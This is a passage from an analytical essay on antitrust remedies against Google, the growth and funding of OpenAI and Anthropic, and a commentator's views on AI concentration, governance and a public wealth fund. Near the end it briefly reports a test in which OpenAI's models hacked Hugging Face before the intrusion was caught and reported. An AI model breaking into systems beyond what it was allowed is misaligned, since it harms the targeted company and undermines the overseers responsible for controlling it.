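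Brinkema refused to order a sale on 2 September 2026, exactly a year after Mehta's ruling, and published her full opinion two weeks later. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), which is critical of the decision, gives the fullest account of Brinkema's reasons. She thought a sale would be too complex, that rules on sharing data and working with rival products would achieve the same thing, and that courts do not break companies up for tying. She also faulted the government for not having found a buyer. Montoya replies that interested companies had testified, but could hardly commit before examining the business.

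Brinkema added that AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web, while acknowledging that AI had advanced less in advertising technology than in search. This reason is weaker than the corresponding one in the search case, where ChatGPT competes with Google for people's questions. An AI system that keeps people from visiting websites would shrink the advertising market for everyone, including AdX's rivals, and Google could keep its monopoly in the smaller market.

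Her order requires AdX to send live bids to rival ad servers and requires both AdX and DFP to work with Prebid, an open-source auction system. It also bars AdWords from favouring Google's exchange. The order lasts six years and exempts DV360, the tool that large advertisers use, from the data-sharing rules. In its press release, the Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling "a significant victory" and credited its lawyers with drawing concessions from Google's executives on the witness stand. Montoya sees the same concessions as evidence that most of the remedies were uncontroversial.

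According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, American agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company. In 2020 Teare feared that the Democrats would "knock down what's there", but so far the courts have kept these companies intact under presidents of both parties.

### Has AI disciplined Google?

Two judges thought that AI might weaken Google, but these were forecasts, so they support Teare's view only up to a point. Mehta wrote only that AI technologies "may yet prove to be game changers". In the same passage, quoted in MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*, he found that nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, Google was still dominant, no new competitor had entered the market and "no existing rival has wrested market share from Google".

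Because the judges expected technology to put some pressure on Google, they put less on it themselves. If that expectation turns out to be wrong, Google will have avoided both the pressure from technology and the stricter treatment the judges would otherwise have imposed.

Teare's claim about clicks is easier to check, because Alphabet reports how many times people click on its advertisements and how much it earns per click. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue per click rose 4%. Together these amount to growth of about 12%, which matches the rise in revenue from search and related products reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That revenue reached $63.35 billion. Over the first nine months of the year, clicks rose 11% and revenue per click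 rose 4%.

Both parts of the claim therefore look wrong for 2026. Paid clicks are a slightly imprecise measure of search because they include clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play store, but search revenue also rose 17% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, and 17% again in the second quarter of 2026, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). These figures don't rule out a dip in early 2025, around the time Teare spoke. But Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described search revenue as continuing to accelerate at the end of that year, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting decline.

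Two points favour Teare. First, growth in clicks slowed in the third quarter. Clicks rose 8% in that quarter and 11% over the first nine months, which implies a rise of about 12% in the first half of the year. Second, one part of Google's advertising business is shrinking. Google showed 14% fewer advertisements on partner websites and apps that quarter, while the price of each rose 14%, leaving revenue slightly lower. These partner sites are much closer to the business in Brinkema's case than to search. So far AI seems to have hurt the open web more than Google's own pages.

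Teare expected trouble because he thought advertisements did not fit neatly into AI answers. Pichai now credits AI with increasing the number of searches, which he said was growing at its fastest rate in five years. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and more searches need not mean more advertising, but the revenue figures suggest that Google has managed the change well enough so far.

These numbers are still consistent with a milder version of the displacement argument, in which competition makes a company spend money and improve its products even if it keeps its customers. Alphabet has promised to buy $924.4 billion worth of chips, servers, electricity and other things in the coming years, and it might have promised less if it had no competitors to fear. But demand could also easily explain the spending, since Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year. Investors seem to think neither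 AI nor the courts have done the company much harm. Alphabet's shares rose 45% in the year after Mehta refused to break it up, adding $1.3 trillion to its value, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026).

### The appeals

Supporters of tougher enforcement instead see Google's success in AI as evidence that the company can use money and customers from its search monopoly to win the next market too, and that the courts have let it. In a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, the states warned that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as reported in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The worry is that a ban on exclusive deals doesn't help much if one bidder is far richer than the others. A phone maker may now carry a rival's search engine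 or chatbot alongside Google's, but Google can still pay the most for the best place on the screen.

Gemini's growth fits this argument without proving it. Google's AI app had reached a billion users by October 2026, but Google also improved its models and could promote them through Android and its own websites. A ban on payments to Apple would not have affected either. To show that the payments mattered, the enforcers would need to know how Gemini would have done without them. Teare's side would also have trouble proving its case if an AI company took customers from Google, because that may be partly due to Mehta's order, which kept Google from securing exclusive placement on phones for Gemini as it had for search.

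The Justice Department and the states filed notices of appeal in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). In July they asked the court to uphold the finding that Google monopolized search but to reverse the ruling that lets it keep sharing revenue with Apple and others. Google has also appealed and wants the whole verdict overturned. It argued in an October brief, described in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The dispute is over whether paying to be the default counts as competition on the merits or kept better products from being considered, since hardly anyone disputes the principle itself.

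Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the search case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the order. Google complained in October that the enforcers' proposals went beyond what Mehta intended.

The advertising case is at an earlier stage. Brinkema gave the two sides 30 days from her September order to submit a joint final judgment (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). The Justice Department said that month that it was considering its options, which include appealing her refusal to order a sale. Publishers, including Gannett and the Daily Mail, are also suing Google in New York. In October they urged the judge not to postpone their trial because of Google's appeal, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers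 Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

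## AI labs as the new giants, 2025 and 2026

While the courts were deciding what to do about Google's older businesses, OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the most valuable private companies in the world. Their growth appears to support Teare's long-held prediction that new companies would displace old ones, though how strongly depends on who owns the labs and who supplies their computers.

### Looser ties and larger sums

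In October 2025 OpenAI replaced Microsoft's capped share of its profits with an ordinary stake of about 27%, and Microsoft gave up what remained of its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, leaving OpenAI free to rent computers from Microsoft's rivals. An amendment in April 2026 also let OpenAI sell its models through those rivals' clouds. Google and Amazon made new commitments to Anthropic, which had never been tied exclusively to either of them. Microsoft and Amazon also began to back each other's partners. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and in 2026 Amazon committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI.

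Microsoft lost control but did very well financially. OpenAI's next big funding round raised $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion, according to the AI training firm SmarterX. Excluding the new money, the valuation was $730 billion. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares and its stake was not otherwise diluted, its holding was worth about $197 billion, about fourteen times what it had invested by the end of 2024.

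The labs' spending on computing is larger still. SmarterX puts OpenAI's commitments at more than $600 billion over five years, about five times what it raised in that record round. Anthropic struck $517 billion of computing deals in eleven months, according to a headline on The Information's *OpenAI Astra Sparks AGI Debate, Anthropic Pushes Into Payments* (2026). Some of this money will go to companies other than Microsoft, Amazon and Google. But neither lab could keep growing without suppliers this large, and there are very few of them.

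AI labs and cloud companies depend on each other. A cloud company that builds data centres for a lab needs the lab to pay for them and would struggle to find another tenant of that size. This gives OpenAI and Anthropic bargaining power that a small startup renting the same chips doesn't have.

### From checkmate to a race without a finish

At the end of 2025, by Keen's summary, Teare argued in his newsletter that nobody is winning the AI race because AI is an endless cycle of innovation, not a race. He thought it better to ask whether AI solves real problems, whether anyone can fund a $200 trillion industrial rebuild, and whether people will share the rewards fairly. This contradicts his position eighteen months earlier, when he declared checkmate against Google, which assumed a contest that could be won.

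Teare's newer view fits the evidence better, including his own habits. On 7 February 2026 he told Keen that the Chinese system Kimi had been the first to set a "swarm" of AI agents to work on a single task, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had followed within about three weeks, leaving Google's Gemini "a generation behind". Teare had used Anthropic's products for years, but had switched to OpenAI's new Codex app the day before the recording. He had also produced his newsletter with three AI systems to compare them, and thought Claude's version wasn't very good. By late May, according to Keen in *Anthropic Trounces OpenAI with Its Papal Pivot*, he was calling Claude 4.8 "fantastic" because it had rebuilt a workflow at SignalRank in an hour.

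A customer like that is hard to lock in. But Teare mostly moved among a handful of very well-funded companies, and frequent changes of leader within a small group don't mean outsiders can join it.

In the February conversation, Teare also said that Microsoft had "become a utility in the AI world, a bit like Oracle". He argued that it could charge OpenAI and others rent for infrastructure but would not be the company "that transforms our experience". Keen's episode notes extend the claim to Amazon, but in the transcript Teare makes it only about Microsoft.

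Teare meant it as a demotion when he called Microsoft a utility, but utilities can be very powerful. People can't easily do without electricity or water and often have only one supplier, so governments commonly regulate the price. If Microsoft has become a utility, the antitrust problem has moved to the chips and data centers that AI runs on, where FTC staff had already worried that a cloud company might reserve scarce chips for its partner. The label was also premature, because Microsoft owned a large part of OpenAI and had models of its own. In May it joined Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in promising the government early access to its models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

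Teare judged the other incumbents more favorably. He expected Google, which planned to invest $185 billion that year, to "go the whole way" and become an AI company. He called Meta "a laggard" but thought it would probably figure things out because it had so much money and time. This concedes a large advantage to incumbents, since Meta can fall a generation behind and pay for another attempt, whereas a young company in the same position would probably run out of money.

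Teare has experienced this imbalance himself. He ran RealNames, which let people type plain words into a browser instead of a web address and relied heavily on Microsoft's browser. He told Keen, "I remember thinking I could beat Microsoft in a fight", but he lost.

### Ten trillion dollars

In 2025 Teare speculated that OpenAI would soon be worth $10 trillion and Anthropic $5 trillion, according to notes by Keen, who asked whether his friend had lost his mind. In an earlier episode, Teare had told Keen he suspected OpenAI would be worth $5 trillion by 2028. The table compares the $10 trillion and $5 trillion forecasts with the figures for 2026. The Anthropic valuation and funding round come from Keen's May notes, and the other 2026 figures come from SmarterX and The Information.

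| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation, spring 2026 | $852 billion | $900 billion |
| Raised in that round | $122 billion | $65 billion |
| Computing commitments | Over $600 billion in five years | $517 billion of deals in eleven months |
| Incumbent investors, including pledges | Microsoft and Amazon | Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| Teare's forecast | $10 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Growth still needed | About 12 times | About 5.6 times |

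Keen's notes compare a $900 billion valuation for Anthropic with $730 billion for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure matches the company's valuation before its new investment, so the gap may be smaller than $170 billion. If Anthropic's figure includes its own new investment, the comparable figure for OpenAI is $852 billion, and Anthropic leads by $48 billion.

Either way, the order contradicts Teare's expectation that OpenAI would be worth twice as much as Anthropic. According to the chapter list for the May episode, he admitted he had been wrong about OpenAI's dominance. The two men then discussed the difference between dominating the consumer market and the corporate one. In February Teare had joked that Anthropic had no advertisements because it had no consumers, but it evidently caught up without needing many.

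Part of the reasoning behind such huge numbers appears in another set of notes by Keen. Teare expected AI to add $20 trillion to the world's annual output by 2035. Multiplying that by 20 gives $400 trillion of company value, which makes an investment of $3 trillion look small. The multiplication doesn't work, because investors pay about 20 times a company's profits, and most of a country's output goes on wages and other costs. If a tenth of the extra output became profit, the same multiple would give $40 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic would need more than a third of that between them to reach Teare's $15 trillion.

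Teare also argued that the investment can't fail as a whole, because trained models keep their value when their owners go bankrupt. He compared them to the Channel Tunnel, which outlived the financial collapse of the project that built it. But models can become outdated much faster than a tunnel, which is still usable after thirty years. By his own account, Gemini had fallen a generation behind in three weeks.

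In May Teare was much more sceptical about valuations. In Keen's account, he doubted Anthropic's reported revenue, citing Om Malik and the *All-In* podcast, and predicted that the numbers would look different in the audited accounts that a stock market listing requires. Keen replied that the venture funds had seen the books. Teare answered that the funds expected to double or triple their money at the listing, whether or not the revenue was solid. Keen notes that Teare offered no proof of misreporting. But if Teare is right about the investors' motives, a $900 billion valuation is weak evidence of what a lab is worth, and so are the prices that would make his own forecasts come true.

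### An open market or a new concentration?

The first argument for an open market is that people can easily change models. According to *Notable links* (2026), a weekly roundup of technology writing, AI models have "very little moat" beyond brand loyalty and superficial switching costs. It says the real protection against competition comes from the services around the models, such as contracts and connections to a customer's other systems.

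Free competitors make switching easier still. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model itself, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. In July 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that Kimi K3 had shown such models could "stand toe-to-toe" with the closed ones from the leading labs. That month, according to Keen in *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?*, Teare explained that Chinese labs had kept up without large numbers of Nvidia's chips by distilling American models, which means questioning them through their public interfaces and training their own models on the answers. If distillation works reliably, labs that spend hundreds of billions to get ahead will keep their lead only briefly.

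The opposite case rests on revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic take 89% of AI startups' revenue, according to a headline on The Information's *Thinking Machines Co-founders Head to OpenAI, Zuckerberg's AI Warning* (2026). That isn't a share of the whole AI market, because it leaves out established companies such as Google and Microsoft, but it does suggest that the third and fourth largest startups are far behind the first two.

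Teare sees similar concentration in his own trade. In February he told Keen that most venture capital now passes through about five funds, which are "sucking the air out of the room". He said seed investors, who find companies before others have heard of them, were being "starved of oxygen". He thought the best would survive and those in the middle were in danger. This is the clearest concern about concentration he voices in his own words, and it is about investors like those he works among. When Keen suggested that the whole economy had become winner-take-all, Teare answered "Yeah", though Keen's 2025 notes had listed the opposite as a lesson of their conversation.

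The labs are also moving into their customers' businesses. Teare said he stopped using a program he had built for himself because OpenAI's agents did the job better and saved him about two hours. Adobe, Salesforce and Workday lost much of their market value that week as investors concluded that AI agents could also replace commercial software. By June, Anthropic was "blindsiding" partners such as Figma and Canva by entering the software business, according to The Information's *Inside SpaceX's Historic $2T IPO* (2026).

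Teare sees this as displacement, and he expects the S&P 500 to look nothing like today's in ten years. It also resembles Khan's 2017 warning that a platform other companies depend on can use its position to enter their markets. Both accounts can be true. Users may well gain from a better design tool from Anthropic. The problem would be if Anthropic gave its own tool better access to its models than it gave Figma, and nothing in The Information's summary indicates that it has.

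Competition among AI models is real and includes newcomers from San Francisco and Beijing. Chips, data centres and the capital to pay for them are much more concentrated, and the incumbents profit from supplying them whichever lab is ahead. Google profits as a maker of models, a supplier of computing and a shareholder in Anthropic. The two labs are good evidence that a startup could reach the top after 2015, but weaker evidence that another could do it now without selling part of itself to one of the same few companies.

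In early 2026 Musk merged xAI with his rocket company SpaceX, planning to put solar-powered data centres in orbit. Teare called the goal "audacious" and reported, without endorsing, Musk's claim that most of the power for AI would be in space within 36 months. If the plan worked, a company from outside the five incumbents would own most of the AI stack. That would break the incumbents' hold on computing, and it would also come close to creating the single all-purpose AI company that Keen says made Teare nervous in 2024.

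### Sellers, buyers and the state

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, use the company's best technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Much of Silicon Valley supported him, but Teare did not. In *Is Anthropic Wrong?*, Keen (2026) reports that Teare said "He's blundered here" and accused Amodei of trying to set government policy "through a sales contract". Keen paraphrases Teare's principle as "vendors don't set policy".

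The business newsletter Stratechery took a similar view in *Government Organizations*, calling Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position "intolerable". A week later, in *No AI Good Guys?*, Teare also blamed Sam Altman, telling Keen that Altman and Amodei were "both naughty boys in the playground". Altman had publicly backed Amodei's position and then signed his own contract with the department.

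The principle is too broad. Sellers often restrict the use of their products, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere, as the department did when it signed with OpenAI. American law generally lets a business choose whom it deals with, which was Apple's best argument in the case Teare thought unjust. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in late March a federal judge granted the company an emergency reprieve. In Keen's notes in *Don't Fight the Last War*, Teare says that Anthropic "took the bait" and that governments get to decide how to use weapons. The notes record no objection from him to the designation, though someone who distrusts state power might be expected to object.

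His position makes more sense alongside what he told Keen in May about companies in general. "I don't look to companies to be moral guides", he said. He wanted them to grow fast and make a profit, and thought moral guidance was a job for politics. On that view, a lab that lectures the Pentagon is taking on a job that belongs to politics. But Teare also finds politics massively disappointing. In July, in Keen's paraphrase, he complained that regulators like Khan treat consumers as children and that government can't keep up with technology. When pressed in May on who was left to give moral guidance, he reluctantly named the populists, which Keen's notes present as a symptom of political failure rather than a solution.

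In June the government started to control who could use the labs' models. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over a cybersecurity concern, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). By Keen's account, the department then told OpenAI and Anthropic that they needed approval for their choice of customers, under a supposedly voluntary arrangement. In *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!*, Keen quotes Teare as saying that the "frontier AI companies invited the government into the room" and that it was now behaving "as if it owns the door".

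This is consistent with his view of the Pentagon dispute. Teare accepts that a government, as a customer, can decide how to use what it has bought, but he resents it acting as a regulator and deciding what other people may buy.

His charge against the labs has two parts. The first, that they asked for government involvement, is fair at least to Amodei, who maintained even during the June dispute that the state should be able to restrict dangerous technologies, though he objected to how it had used that power. The second is that the labs deliberately exaggerated the danger to build a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Keen's notes give no evidence for this claim about motive. The first models to be restricted were Anthropic's own, which would be a strange result for a company seeking a moat. Fortune's *Anthropic's Fable is back. But U.S. AI policy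 is still a mess* (2026) reported that the government lifted those controls around the start of July.

Rules can still protect the largest labs even if nobody intends them to. Techdirt quotes a news report in which executives at other companies feared that new restrictions would cement the leading AI startups' position and leave rival labs permanently behind. Keen's July notes similarly accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of trying to preserve their dominance by backing a bill in Congress that would require a "kill switch" for AI. Teare and the supporters of antitrust share this worry. He thinks the solution is less government, while they would point out that someone still has to stop dominant companies from writing the rules.

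That month he cited a test in which OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Keen's paraphrase, Teare said that OpenAI caught, stopped and reported the intrusion faster than any regulator could have. That is a good argument for leaving detection to the labs, which can watch their own systems. But a less candid company might have kept quiet, so the example is a poor argument against a law requiring labs to report what they find.

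### ICANN as a model

Teare has also suggested ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, as a model for governing AI. No text has turned up in which he develops the idea, so the details have to come from ICANN itself.

ICANN is a California nonprofit, founded in 1998, that coordinates the internet's naming system. It decides which endings, such as .com and .org, can exist, and signs contracts with the companies that run them and the companies that sell names under them. Those companies, other businesses, engineers and ordinary users help write its policies. Governments sit on a committee that advises the board. A seller that breaks its contract can lose its accreditation, and with it the right to register names directly.

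An ICANN for AI would presumably work similarly. Labs would sign contracts promising, for instance, to test their models and report accidents, and a council of developers, users and researchers would write the terms. Governments would advise but not license each model. This would suit Teare, who dislikes state regulators, and it could work across borders more easily than an American agency can.

The difficulty is enforcement. ICANN has power because almost every computer on the internet relies on the same master list of domain endings, so a company that leaves the system becomes very hard to find. AI has no such list, so a lab that refused to sign could go on training and selling models, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied. Chip makers and cloud companies could refuse to supply labs that don't sign, but that would make Microsoft, Amazon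 and Google the gatekeepers. An agreement among competitors to shut out a rival might also break antitrust law.

The ICANN model also involves government and regulation. The US Commerce Department, which also restricted Anthropic's models, prompted ICANN's creation and kept a supervisory role until 2016. ICANN's contracts are rules too, and have even limited the wholesale price of a .com name. Supporting the model is consistent with opposing *state* regulation, but it requires trusting a body that lets the companies it regulates help write its policy. Teare had accused the labs of wanting that kind of influence over the law. People inside ICANN do not seem eager to govern AI. Roberto (2026), writing on one of its mailing lists during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, thought that governing AI was probably outside ICANN's scope, though he called ICANN a "partial" answer to the same question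 about the internet.

### A share for everyone

Teare has put more effort into the question of who should own AI. In one episode, *Everything Is Possible, Nothing Is Inevitable*, Keen describes him as seeing two possible futures, one in which a few people own everything and one in which everybody prospers. In another, according to Keen, he imagined corporate taxes of up to 98% to spread the profits of automation. This is remarkable for an opponent of antitrust, because a tax that high would take almost all the profits from shareholders, who would still own all the pieces after a breakup.

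By 2026 Teare favoured shares over taxes. In May he welcomed Altman's shift from a universal basic income to giving people a stake in AI companies. In June Keen repeated a rumour that OpenAI had offered the US government a 50% stake in a sovereign wealth fund. The *Financial Times* instead reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, with other American labs giving similar stakes if they agreed. Altman described this as a way to share AI's gains with the public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions less charitable explanations, including that he wanted government contracts or President Trump's friendship.

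In July Teare proposed a "Human Wealth Fund" that would hold a slice of equity from every important AI company on behalf of all citizens. In *Who Owns Intelligence*, Keen reports that Teare compared AI companies to a bottling plant. In this comparison, nobody can own intelligence because it is the sum of everyone's experience, but private companies are better than governments at bottling it. In August Teare told Keen, in *Let Them Eat Intelligence*, that human knowledge "should not be trapped inside experts, institutions, or companies".

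The fund provides a mechanism that Teare left out in 2020, when he wrote that the surplus from automation would become "social". It would also let him leave the giants intact, since the public would profit from their size. But people would share in the labs' monopoly profits while paying the monopoly prices, and a government holding the shares for them would lose money whenever it acted against the companies. Norway's oil fund, Teare's stated model, doesn't pay citizens directly either. The state owns it and spends part of the return through its budget.

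The amount per person would be modest unless the stake were large. A 5% stake in OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each person in the United States. If OpenAI and Anthropic together reached the $15 trillion Teare forecast, 5% of both would be worth about $2,200 per person. A fund that paid out 3% of its value annually, roughly Norway's guideline, would then give each American $66 a year.
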